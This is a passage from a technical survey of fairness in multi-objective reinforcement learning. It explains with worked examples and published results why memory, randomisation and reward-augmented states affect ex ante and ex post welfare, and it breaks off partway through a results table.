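Their product is highest at $\lambda = 7/8$, where both returns are 7.25 and the weights are equal. With these weights, (10, 1) beats (5, 2) in state 1, while (1, 5) and (5, 1) tie in state 0. The policy therefore maximises its own weighted sum, and no other policy has higher Nash welfare.

If an optimum is a mixture of several policies, they must all score the same under the supporting weights, because each scores at most $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^*$ and their average is exactly $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^*$. With $n$ stakeholders and a welfare function that rises with every return, a mixture of at most $n$ deterministic policies is enough. Li and colleagues also show that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, neighbouring corners of the polytope differ in the action taken in a single state. So with two stakeholders, the optimal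 policy usually needs to randomise in one state and can act deterministically everywhere else.

The best probability depends on where the run begins. If the same example starts in state 1, the Nash optimum always chooses (1, 5) in state 0, and the expected returns are (15.5, 4). A decision-maker who starts in state 1 and later reaches state 0 should therefore keep to $\lambda = 1$, even though $\lambda = 7/8$ is best for a run that starts in state 0. With a single reward, by contrast, one policy is best from every starting state.

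### Finding the optimum

A planner cannot simply replace concave welfare with the supporting weights and run an ordinary algorithm, because the weights depend on $\mathbf{V}^*$, which the planner is trying to find. Even with the right weights, which are equal in the example, an ordinary algorithm may return (12.5, 2), (6.5, 8) or anything between them, since all of these add up to 14.5. Lu and colleagues point out that a tiny error in the weights breaks this tie in favour of a corner, so adjusting the weights never settles on the mixture. They add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the rewards so that the learner selects a particular mixture.

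If the transition probabilities are known, a more direct method is to maximise $W$ over occupancy measures, subject to the balance equations, and then normalise the optimal measure to get the policy. This is a concave maximisation problem, and Kim and colleagues extend the method to learning from stored data.

Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, let the weights change during learning. In each round, their algorithm estimates the current policy's expected returns, weights each stakeholder's rewards by the partial derivative of $W$ at that estimate, and updates the policy accordingly. The estimated update direction is biased because the derivative at an estimated return differs on average from the derivative at the true one. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number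 of sampled runs, and they prove that the algorithm still converges to the global optimum.

The minimum may have no gradient at the optimum because of its kink. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead chooses, among all weights that add up to 1, those that make the best achievable weighted sum as small as possible. In the two-state example, with weight $w$ on the first stakeholder, the best weighted sum is the largest of $2 + 10.5w$, $8 - 1.5w$ and $8.5 - 4.5w$. This sum is smallest at $w = 1/2$, where its value of 7.25 equals the best achievable minimum.

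### If the policy may not toss coins

A decision-maker may have good reasons to avoid randomisation. Roijers and colleagues mention clinical treatment, where flipping a coin to choose a patient's therapy may be inappropriate. Without randomisation, the achievable vectors need not form a convex set, and a policy can gain by changing its action over time.

Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. There is one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always choosing (1, 1) gives returns of $1/(1-\gamma)$ each, and no other deterministic stationary policy is at least as good for both stakeholders. Alternating between the other two actions gives

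$$\left( \frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\; \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \right),$$

which is better for both whenever $\gamma > 1/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the steady compromise gives (10, 10) and alternation gives about (15.8, 14.2).

Tossing a fair coin at every step gives expected returns of (15, 15), which is slightly better still under Nash welfare. Tossing it once at the start to choose which of the two extreme actions to repeat forever gives the same expected returns, and therefore the same ex ante welfare. In any one run, however, the single toss produces (30, 0) or (0, 30), while repeated tosses produce returns with a standard deviation of only about 3.4 around 15.

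An agent can also alternate between policies from one run to the next. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, discuss a simulated submarine that trades time against treasure. Alternating between a 1-step trip for a treasure of 1 and a 19-step trip for 124 averages 10 steps and 62.5 units per trip. This takes less time and yields more treasure than always taking 14 steps for 50. They warn that averages can hide problems. A fishing company that alternates between huge and tiny catches may run out of storage after one trip and disappoint its customers after the next.

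Vamplew and colleagues argue that when rewards are random, a deterministic policy for ex ante welfare should add up expected rewards rather than the rewards people actually received. Suppose Ruth first gets 2 or 6 with equal chances and Sam gets nothing, after which the assistant can give (Ruth, Sam) either (1, 7) or (0, 10). An assistant that maximises the product of the actual totals chooses (1, 7) if Ruth got 2 (21 against 20) and (0, 10) if she got 6 (60 against 49). The expected totals are then (4.5, 8.5), with a product of 38.25. An assistant that counts Ruth's first reward as 4 always chooses (0, 10), which gives expected totals of (4, 10) and a product of 40.

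Their rule is a sound correction for this kind of mistake, but it does not always find the best deterministic policy. In the example with the shop's random choice, an assistant that uses expected rewards counts last week as (2, 2) whichever dessert the shop chose, so its purchase this week does not depend on that choice. The expected totals are then (5, 3) or (3, 5), with a product of 15. Buying the opposite of last week's dessert is also deterministic, but it uses the shop's random choice in place of a coin flip and gives (4, 4), with a product of 16.

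Random transitions cause more trouble, because the best action in one branch can depend on what happens in branches the current run did not take. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, study a spaceship that must fly from planet A to planet B and back in the shortest average time, with at least an 88% chance of success. (This threshold is not a concave welfare function, but it also applies to averages over many runs.) From B, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the safe one. A learner that considers only the rest of the trip will choose the direct route, since 90% is enough. To stay above 88% overall, it must then take the safe route out, which gives 90% success in an average time of 19.9. Flying direct on the way out and safely on the way back has the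 same success rate but an average time of 14.5. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first reported that this type of learning algorithm can settle on such a dominated policy.

Letting the ship choose its route at random improves the result again. The ship can also teleport, which takes no time but succeeds only 85% of the time. If it takes the safe route out with probability 0.2, teleports out otherwise, and always takes the safe route back, it succeeds exactly 88% of the time with an average time of 11.2.

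### Long-run averages

Some decision-makers care about each stakeholder's undiscounted average reward per step over an infinite run. In that case, a stationary policy may not reach the optimum even if it randomises.

Consider a mobile clinic that serves two villages. A day in village A gives its residents 1 unit, a day in village B gives its residents 1 unit, and a day spent travelling gives nobody anything. Suppose a stationary rule leaves A each morning with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, both above zero. The long-run averages are

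$$\left( \frac{q(1-p)}{p+q},\; \frac{p(1-q)}{p+q} \right).$$

With $p = q = 0.1$ each village averages 0.45, and with $p = q = 0.01$ each averages 0.495. Lowering the probabilities further brings the averages closer to (1/2, 1/2), but at zero the clinic never moves and one village gets everything, so there is no best stationary rule.

The clinic does reach (1/2, 1/2) in the limit if its stays keep getting longer, with one day in A, two in B, three in A and so on. After $T$ days it has made about $\sqrt{2T}$ trips, so the share of time lost to travel shrinks towards zero, as does the imbalance between the villages. The stays must not grow too fast, because if each were twice as long as the last, A's average would swing between about one third and two thirds for ever. To follow this timetable, the clinic must keep track of the date, but not of the benefits each village has received.

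Cheung (2019), in *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*, proves a version for any number of such places, in which every stationary policy falls short by an amount that does not vanish as the run gets longer. Cheung also shows that switching too often wastes time and switching too rarely leaves the rewards unbalanced. These two losses are of the same order when the number of switches grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does under the clinic's timetable.

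Cheung applies the welfare function to the averages within a run. If only expected averages count instead, the clinic can start in A, toss a coin on the first morning to decide whether to move, and then stay put forever. The expected averages are (1/2, 1/2), although one village has no clinic after the first day. This policy still isn't stationary, because it treats the first morning in A differently from every later one.

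Discounting restores the original result. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a start in A, the ex ante Nash optimum is (50, 49.5). The clinic reaches it by leaving A with probability 1/101 each morning and never returning. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this probability falls to zero, so in the limit the clinic never leaves A.

The difficulty with averages also disappears if every stationary policy keeps returning to the same group of states. Suppose that on 1% of days, chosen at random, the clinic must spend the day moving to the other village. The rule "never leave voluntarily" then gives each village an average of 0.495, and no policy can give both more.

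## Why the past matters when actual returns count

In the example where the shop picks the first dessert at random, an assistant that remembers the shop's choice gives Ruth and Sam the same expected totals as one that tosses a coin, but the actual totals can differ. The assistant that remembers always produces (4, 4), with a geometric mean of 4. The coin-tossing assistant produces (4, 4) half the time and (6, 2) or (2, 6) otherwise, so its expected geometric mean is about 3.73.

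A policy without memory can randomize to take each action as often as a policy with memory does, but it cannot base its choice on what happened earlier in the run. This limitation affects ex post welfare but not ex ante welfare.

### An example with n stakeholders

Forgetting costs the household about 7%. Fan and colleagues give an example where it can cost almost everything. Each run has three steps:

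1. Chance selects one of $n$ stakeholders, each with probability $1/n$. Nobody receives anything yet.
2. The selected stakeholder receives 1 unit, and the process moves to a state that is the same whomever chance selected.
3. The policy picks one stakeholder to leave out, and everyone else receives 1 unit.

A policy that takes the first step into account gives nothing more to the stakeholder who already has a unit. Everyone finishes with 1 unit, so Nash welfare, measured by the geometric mean, is 1.

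A stationary policy leaves out stakeholder $i$ with some fixed probability $p_i$. If it happens to leave out the person who already has a unit, Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that person finishes with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. The expected value is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{n}\, p_i = \frac{1}{n},$$

whatever the probabilities are. With ten stakeholders, that is 0.1 instead of 1. A clock doesn't help, because the policy always makes its choice at step 3.

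The problem does not show up in ex ante welfare. If the policy leaves out each person with probability $1/n$, everyone's expected return is $1/n + (1 - 1/n) = 1$, so ex ante Nash welfare is 1. No policy can do better, because the returns always add up to $n$. A decision-maker who maximises ex ante welfare therefore has no reason to prefer the policy with memory, although its ex post welfare is $n$ times as high.

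The loss is this large only because a mistake leaves somebody with nothing. If ten stakeholders each start with 1 unit, a mistake produces one return of 1, one of 3 and eight of 2. The geometric mean is then about 1.94 instead of 2, so forgetting lowers welfare by less than 3%. Under egalitarian welfare, the same mistake still cuts welfare from 2 to 1. Memory helps most when the welfare function is very sensitive to the worst-off person, or when somebody may end up with nothing.

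### No memory, a clock or a record of rewards

A policy can have no memory, a clock, or a record of the accumulated reward vector. In the taxi example from Peng, Tian and Fain, a clock is enough because a fixed schedule always reaches the balanced totals (1, 1). The driver can work out in advance what each neighbourhood will have received, so a record of past rewards would add nothing.

Randomness changes this. Suppose the taxi has four intervals, and in the first there is an equal chance that a group worth 3 units or nobody is waiting in A. If the group is there, the driver should serve it, then leave for B and finish with (3, 2). If nobody is there, the driver should stay for one ride in A before leaving, and finish with (1, 1). This policy's expected geometric mean is about 1.72. A fixed schedule must treat both cases the same way. The best one always stays in A for the extra ride, which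 gives (4, 1) or (1, 1) and an expected geometric mean of 1.5.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that all three levels of memory can differ within a single process. Their example works like a nurse who visits either Ruth or Sam every second day and returns to the clinic in between. Chance decides who gets the first visit, with equal probabilities, and the nurse chooses all the later ones. Each visit is worth 1 unit, discounted by the day on which it happens. The total is fixed, so their objective amounts to minimising the expected squared gap between the two returns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policies compare as follows:

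| What the nurse knows | Policy | Expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the past | Toss a fair coin before each visit | 2.91 |
| The date | Alternate, always starting with Sam | 1.20 |
| Who has had which visits | Alternate, starting with whoever missed the first visit | 0.31 |

The fair coin is the best stationary policy. A timetable can do better than the one in the table, but none can bring the expected gap below 1, because the first visit puts either Ruth or Sam ahead by 1, and a timetable that ignores who received it is as likely to widen that gap as to narrow it. Everything after the random start is deterministic, so uncertainty about the starting state is enough to make a record of past visits useful.

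The experiments by Fan and colleagues show a similar pattern in learned policies. Their algorithm adds the rewards received so far to its estimates of future rewards before it chooses an action. In a taxi simulation, an agent that used the same estimates but ignored past rewards had lower Nash welfare and a lower average return. A clock-based method, which served one route for 227 steps before switching to the next, performed almost as well as their algorithm. In the earlier simulation, where gold, gems and swords appear and vanish at random, the clock-based method had much lower Nash welfare than their algorithm because it ignored nearby resources when it was scheduled to collect another kind.

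### Memory in place of randomness

The best policy for ex ante welfare often has to randomise. For ex post welfare, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* that a policy that can use the whole past never needs to randomise. After any history, the expected welfare of a lottery between two actions is the average of the expected welfare of each, so the better action does at least as well as the lottery.

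Mutti and colleagues also relate the loss from forgetting to how much the best action in a state varies with the history that led there. If it never varies, forgetting loses nothing. They add that where it does vary, the best policy with only a clock has to randomise. The example with $n$ stakeholders contradicts this, since a policy that always leaves out the same person scores $1/n$, as every lottery does. A policy with a clock uses the probabilities for a given state and step at most once in a run. Expected welfare is therefore linear in those probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always among the best policies with a clock. Randomising can help only a stationary policy, which applies the same probabilities at many steps, as it does in the taxi and nurse examples.

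### When accumulated rewards can be ignored

If welfare is a weighted sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they cannot affect the choice.

If the starting state is known and transitions and rewards are deterministic, a policy needs to track only the time step. The best policy then produces a single sequence of actions, which the decision-maker can write down in advance. The planner still has to consider everyone's total rewards to find that sequence, and the search can be computationally hard. The sequence also doesn't specify what to do if somebody departs from it by mistake.

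If stakeholders receive rewards only at the final step, the accumulated reward vector is zero until then, so it carries no information. The planner can replace each final reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ with the number $W(\mathbf{r})$ and use the ordinary Bellman equation, including the time step in the state if the horizon is fixed. This works only if the final rewards depend on the final state and action alone. Delaying everyone's rewards until the end would not remove the need for memory, because the final rewards would then depend on the history.

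Sometimes the state already contains the relevant information. If the example with $n$ stakeholders had a separate state at step 3 for each person whom chance might have selected, a stationary policy would score 1. In other cases, the best action is the same after different histories. In the earlier example from Roijers and colleagues, adding (4, 4) maximises the product of the totals after either history.

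Undiscounted long-run averages are another exception. Suppose every stationary policy keeps returning to the same group of states, as in the clinic with forced moves. Each stakeholder's average over a very long run then almost certainly equals its expected value, so a stationary policy has the same welfare ex post as ex ante. Since ex post welfare is never higher than ex ante welfare, the best stationary policy for ex ante welfare is also the best of all policies for ex post welfare.

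### The cost of optimising the wrong objective

Ex ante welfare is easier to optimise, so it is tempting to use it even when a policy will run only once. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study what this shortcut costs. They let $\mathbf{d}_n$ be the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in each state, averaged over $n$ independent runs, and judge it by a function $F$. (Welfare fits this form if rewards depend only on the state and there is no discounting, because the returns are then a linear function of these shares.) They compare two objectives:

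$$\zeta_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{d}_n)], \qquad \zeta_\infty(\pi) = F(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{d}_n]).$$

With $n = 1$, $\zeta_n$ corresponds to ex post welfare, while $\zeta_\infty$ corresponds to ex ante welfare. The cost of optimising the wrong objective is how much worse the best policy for $\zeta_\infty$ scores on $\zeta_n$ than the best policy for $\zeta_n$ does. They prove that, except with a probability of at most $\delta$, this cost is no larger than

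$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $T$ is the length of a run, and $L$ limits how fast $F$ can change.

The bound shows that the loss disappears as the number of runs grows, but it is of little use for a single run. With three states, ten steps, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 253 when $n = 1$. The loss can never exceed 2 in this case, because the absolute differences between two sets of time shares add up to at most 2. The bound falls below 2 only after about 16,000 runs.

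The experiments are more informative about single runs. In one, Mutti and colleagues gave an agent the task of dividing six steps evenly among three states. The policy optimised for a single run used its memory and succeeded every time. The policy optimised for many runs randomised its actions in all three states and sometimes left the visits unbalanced. In another, the agent had to match an expert that had spent one third of its time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy again matched the target exactly, while the many-run policy sometimes missed it.

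Santos and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in discounted problems. Their planner keeps a record of the current run and simulates thousands of possible continuations before each action. They compared it with a random policy and the best policy for the many-run objective. Scores are averages over single runs, and lower is better.

| Task | Random policy | Optimised for many runs | Planned for a single run |
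|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest of three costs low, small process | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Spend equal time in every state, small process | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Spend equal time in every state, taxi simulation | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Imitate another policy, small process | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitate another policy, taxi simulation | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The task with three costs is the closest to a fairness problem, since keeping the largest cost low is egalitarian welfare with costs in place of rewards. In this task, the many-run policy improved on random behaviour by less than half as much as the planner did. The planner only approximates the best single-run policy, so the true loss from optimising the wrong objective may be larger. However, each figure comes from only ten runs, and the taxi imitation task shows no measurable loss.

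Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between the objectives fades when the horizon is infinite. This holds for long-run averages in processes like the clinic with forced moves, but Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that it fails with discounting. Early steps make up a large share of a discounted total however long the run lasts, so later steps may not balance the early ones. In their counterexample, a policy randomly picks one of two places at the start and stays there for ever. Each run is spent entirely in one place, although the expected time is split between both.

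They also prove a lower bound on how far a stationary policy's score over $K$ runs differs from its many-run score. The difference is at least

$$\frac{c}{2K} \sum_{s,a} \operatorname{Var}\big[\hat d(s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat d(s,a)$ is the discounted share of a single run that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ measures how strongly the objective curves. So a policy whose runs vary a lot must score noticeably worse in a single run than its many-run score suggests. The bound concerns the evaluation of one policy, and does not say how much better another policy would have done.

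### Scoring the best of several attempts

Memory can also help when the objective is the opposite of fair. Developers often let a language model attempt a difficult problem $K$ times and count only the best result, which is called max@k. In *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) study the case where the model makes its attempts in sequence and can use what happened in earlier ones.

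In a version of their example, an agent has two attempts, and the better score counts. A safe method scores 1/2 with probability 0.9 and a risky method scores 1 with probability 1/4; both score 0 otherwise. Without memory, the best plan is to try each method once, which gives an expected best score of 0.5875. With memory, the agent should try the safe method first. If it works, the agent should try the risky method next, since a failure would still leave it with a best score of 1/2. If the safe method fails, the agent should try it again. This plan raises the expected best score to 0.6075.

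The gain is small here, but Poiani and colleagues prove that for every $K \ge 2$ there is a problem in which the best policy with memory scores at least $1.24 - O(1/K)$ times as much as the best policy without it. This holds even though the policies without memory may use both the step number and the attempt number. The agent needs to remember only the best score from earlier attempts and the running total of the current one, though in some problems dropping either number lowers the expected result.

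## Adding accumulated rewards to the state

An assistant that wants Ruth and Sam to finish the year with balanced totals needs to know their totals so far, but not the purchases that produced them. Suppose two different sequences of purchases led to the same totals, with the same goods in the shop and the same number of weeks left. Any plan for the remaining weeks then has the same chance of reaching any given pair of final totals after either sequence. The assistant can therefore choose well if it knows the current state, the accumulated reward vector and the step number.

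These three items make up the augmented state, a term that Vamplew and Foale trace to a 2006 paper by Peter Geibel. Adding the record to the state produces a larger MDP, and ordinary planning methods work on it.

### The augmented process

Write an augmented state as $(s, \mathbf{c}, t)$. Every run starts at $(s_0, \mathbf{0}, 0)$. When the decision-maker takes action $a$, the process moves to

$$\big(s',\; \mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}(s,a),\; t+1\big) \quad \text{with probability } P(s' \mid s,a).$$

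The environment state changes by chance, exactly as before, and the other two entries follow by arithmetic.

The planner works backwards from the end of the run, where only the final totals matter:

$$V_T(s, \mathbf{c}) = W(\mathbf{c}).$$

For earlier steps,

$$V_t(s, \mathbf{c}) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}\big(s',\, \mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}(s,a)\big).$$

In the ordinary Bellman equation, the planner adds each reward to the value of the next state. Here the planner instead adds each reward to the record $\mathbf{c}$ and applies $W$ once, to the completed record. The planner then averages the resulting welfare over chance outcomes, following the definition of ex post welfare.

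Peng and colleagues prove, by induction on the number of steps left, that this recursion gives the highest ex post welfare any history-dependent policy can reach. The recursion doesn't require $W$ to be concave. If the rewards are random, the recursion must also average over the possible rewards, and the planner needs their full distribution unless $W$ is a weighted sum, in which case the mean rewards are enough.

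The method has two drawbacks. The number of possible reward vectors can be very large, and the policy must keep observing rewards after training.

### A two-step example

Vamplew and Foale give an example small enough to solve by hand. In the first step, the two stakeholders receive (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. In the second step, the agent chooses to add either (4, 0) or (0, 4). Welfare is the smaller of the two totals.

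Backward induction starts with the final totals:

| Record before the choice | Add (4, 0) | Add (0, 4) | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | min(8, 0) = 0 | min(4, 4) = 4 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | min(4, 4) = 4 | min(0, 8) = 0 | 4 |

Both records have a value of 4, so the value at the start is $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 4$.

An agent without the record has to use the same probability $q$ of adding (4, 0) in both rows. Its expected welfare is

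$$\tfrac12 \cdot 4(1-q) + \tfrac12 \cdot 4q = 2,$$

whatever $q$ is. Applying the minimum to future rewards alone doesn't help either, because both actions then score 0.

### Turning welfare into a sum of rewards

In the recursion above, all of the welfare arrives at the end of the run. This is no problem for a planner that knows the transition probabilities, but it can make learning slow, since the agent gets no feedback until the last step. Kim and colleagues spread the welfare over the run. In the augmented process, they give each step a single reward equal to the change in welfare that the step causes:

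$$\tilde r_t = W\big(\mathbf{c}_t + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\big) - W(\mathbf{c}_t).$$

(Their own runs are undiscounted, so $\gamma = 1$.) Since $\mathbf{c}_t + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t$ is $\mathbf{c}_{t+1}$, the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde r_t = W(\mathbf{c}_T) - W(\mathbf{c}_0) = W(\mathbf{R}) - W(\mathbf{0}).$$

The last term is a constant, so a policy that maximises the expected sum of these rewards also maximises ex post welfare. Any algorithm for a single reward can therefore be used to find such a policy.

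In the household, with the geometric mean as $W$, a first cake raises welfare from 0 to about 1.73. A tart the next week adds 2.27, while a second cake adds only 1.73. These gains sum to 4 with the tart and 3.46 with the second cake, which equal the welfare of the rewards accumulated over the two weeks.

The agent still has to plan ahead, because choosing the largest immediate increase in welfare can lead to lower welfare at the end. Suppose welfare is the minimum of the accumulated rewards, the first step offers (1, 1) or (5, 0), and the second step always adds (0, 5). Choosing (1, 1) raises welfare to 1 immediately, but the final total is (1, 6), so welfare stays at 1. Choosing (5, 0) leaves welfare at 0 after the first step but leads to a final total of (5, 5), which has a welfare of 5.

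The new reward also doesn't always give early feedback. If ten stakeholders start with nothing, the geometric mean stays at zero until all ten have received something, so the first nine to benefit add nothing to the sum. A sum of logarithms has a different problem, because it starts at minus infinity. Kim and colleagues avoid this by replacing the logarithm with a parabola for returns below 1, so that a return of zero scores $-1.5$. This makes learning possible, but it also limits the penalty for leaving somebody with nothing.

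If $W$ is a weighted sum, the new reward is just $\gamma^t\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t$, which doesn't depend on $\mathbf{c}$.

The same method works for the combined objective $G(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})])$ from Kim and colleagues' framework. Each score in $F$ gets its own telescoping reward, so the expected scores are ordinary expected returns in the augmented process. Maximising $G$ is then an ex ante welfare problem in that process. The best policy may have to randomise, but it needs no memory beyond the augmented state.

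### Replacing the clock when rewards are discounted

Discounting is one reason to keep the step number in the state. Let $\gamma = 1/2$ and let welfare be the minimum. Suppose the accumulated vector is (1, 0) and the one remaining action can earn either (3, 3) or (0, 4).

- At step 1, the discount weight is 1/2. The final totals are (2.5, 1.5) or (1, 2), so (3, 3) is better.
- At step 3, the discount weight is 1/8. The final totals are (1.375, 0.375) or (1, 0.5), so (0, 4) is better.

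The early gap of 1 matters more at step 3 because later rewards have become too small to close it easily. This suggests measuring the past in units of present rewards. Let $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{c}/\gamma^t$. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the return still to come, discounted back to the present step, then the final vector is

$$\mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{x} = \gamma^t(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{x}).$$

Now suppose that $W$ is positively homogeneous, which means that $W(\lambda \mathbf{v}) = \lambda W(\mathbf{v})$ for every $\lambda > 0$. Then

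$$\mathbb{E}\big[W(\mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{X})\big] = \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[W(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{X})\big].$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ multiplies the value of every option equally, so it cannot change which one is best. With an infinite horizon, the decision-maker can therefore choose using $(s, \mathbf{z})$ alone, without tracking the time step. In the example, $\mathbf{z}$ is (2, 0) at step 1 and (8, 0) at step 3, which is why the choices differ. With a fixed number of steps, the decision-maker still needs to know how many are left.

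The rescaled vector is easy to update, because $\mathbf{z}' = (\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{r})/\gamma$. The telescoping reward also keeps its form, since

$$W(\mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}) - W(\mathbf{c}) = \gamma^t \big[W(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{r}) - W(\mathbf{z})\big].$$

The problem is now an ordinary discounted MDP whose state is $(s, \mathbf{z})$ and whose reward is $W(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{r}) - W(\mathbf{z})$.

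Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call $\mathbf{z}$ the agent's "stock". They credit the idea to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who used it in 2011 to limit financial risk with a single reward, and they extend it to reward vectors. They also allow slightly more than positive homogeneity. The clock is unnecessary if there is a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every $\mathbf{v}$,

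$$W(\gamma \mathbf{v}) = \alpha W(\mathbf{v}) + (1-\alpha) W(\mathbf{0}).$$

The minimum, the geometric mean, the other power means and generalised Gini welfare all satisfy this with $\alpha = \gamma$. The plain product of $n$ returns satisfies it with $\alpha = \gamma^n$. A sum of logarithms is undefined at zero, but for positive returns, rescaling adds the same constant to every option's score and so leaves the ranking unchanged. With the smoothed version $\sum_i \log(R_i + 1)$, the decision-maker again needs to know the time step, because the added 1 does not shrink with the discount weight.

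The stock can start at any value. Ávila Pires and colleagues plan for every possible starting stock at once, so one policy can serve stakeholders who begin with different amounts. Someone who thinks the decision-maker should make up for an earlier inequality can enter it as the initial stock, and someone who thinks only new gains should count can start from zero.

Negative starting values can represent entitlements. Suppose Ruth and Sam are each owed 4 units. The stock starts at $(-4, -4)$, and welfare is the sum of $\min(0, \cdot)$ over the two final balances, so shortfalls lower welfare and surpluses add nothing. This function is concave and positively homogeneous, so the policy does not need to track the time step.

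### Four algorithms

The algorithms below all use accumulated rewards, but they need different information and come with different guarantees.

| Algorithm | Information it needs | How it uses past rewards | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare Q-learning | Trial runs | Only when choosing an action | None that the policy is optimal |
| Reward-aware value iteration | Transition probabilities and rewards | Rounds them to a grid | Within a chosen error of the optimum |
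| Distributional planning with stock | Transition probabilities and rewards | Rescales them as stock | Optimal with a finite horizon; shrinking error with discounting if $W$ is not too steep |
| AETDICE | A fixed set of recorded runs | Attaches them to each recorded step | None for a policy learned from limited data |

### Welfare Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard way to learn from trial runs without knowing the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it adjusts the estimate after each step. In the version by Fan and colleagues, each entry is a vector with one estimate per stakeholder. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent picks the action that maximises

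$$W\big(\mathbf{c} + \gamma^t Q(s,a)\big).$$

The table has no entry for $\mathbf{c}$, so it is smaller than the augmented process requires. When the agent updates an estimate, it assumes that the next action will maximise the welfare of future rewards alone. The estimates therefore describe a different policy from the one the agent follows, which takes $\mathbf{c}$ into account when choosing actions.

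This can lead to a bad choice. In the earlier example, the totals are (10, 0) and a state offers (0, 10) or (5, 5). Suppose the agent can either move to that state or take (0, 8) and stop. The best plan is to move and take (0, 10), for final totals of (10, 10). But the table records (5, 5) as the value of moving, since that is the better pair when only future rewards count. Adding it to the past rewards gives (15, 5), which is worse than (10, 8) under both the minimum (5 against 8) and the product (75 against 80). The agent therefore takes (0, 8), even though it would have chosen (0, 10) if it had moved.

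Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has no guarantee of optimality. They do state a theorem that the table converges, but its proof relies on a lemma that one round of updates always brings two different tables closer together. The lemma fails when two actions nearly tie. Suppose one table contains the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1.99) for the next state, and another contains (2, 1) and (1, 2.01). The tables differ by 0.02. Under Nash welfare, however, the update passes back (2, 1) from the first table and (1, 2.01) from the second, and these vectors are about 1 apart. The algorithm may still converge in most problems, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

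In practice, it still beat the memoryless and clock-based agents described earlier, as well as the best weighted sum that Fan and colleagues found by searching over weights. In the taxi simulation, the weighted sum had the highest average return and the lowest Nash welfare, because it concentrated on the shortest routes. Learning slowed as the number of stakeholders grew.

These runs lasted 10,000 steps, so the agent had plenty of time to correct an imbalance. Shorter runs are a harder test because one wasted trip can matter.

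### Reward-aware value iteration

Peng and colleagues apply the recursion on $(s, \mathbf{c}, t)$ directly. With discounting, the accumulated rewards can take very many values, so their algorithm rounds each total down to a multiple of a grid width $\alpha$ after every step. It then fills in a table of values for every state, grid point and step.

Rounding loses less than $\alpha$ per stakeholder per step. With $n$ stakeholders and $T$ steps, the recorded totals are therefore off by less than $nT\alpha$ altogether. Suppose that welfare changes by less than $\varepsilon$ whenever the totals change by less than $\delta$. Setting $\alpha = \delta/(nT)$ then keeps the effect of rounding on welfare below $\varepsilon$. Peng and colleagues prove that, with this grid width, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible ex post welfare. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the computing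 time is at most proportional to

$$|S|^2\, |A| \left( \frac{nT^2}{\delta} \right)^{n},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A planner that treated every possible history separately would need time that grows like $|S|^T$.

For Nash welfare, $\delta$ can be tiny. Changing (0, 100) to (0.0001, 100) raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1, so for two stakeholders, 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires a grid width of 0.0000005 or less. The experiments used a width of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though they do show how the method performs in practice.

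In the main experiment, a taxi had 100 steps on a 15-by-15 grid to serve between two and five groups of passengers. Peng and colleagues compared their planner with Welfare Q-learning and with two methods that serve each group in turn for an equal share of the time. One of these learns how to serve each group from trial runs, and the other computes it from the known transition probabilities. The table shows average scores over ten runs:

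| Measure | Groups | Reward-aware value iteration | Welfare Q-learning | Turns, learned | Turns, computed |
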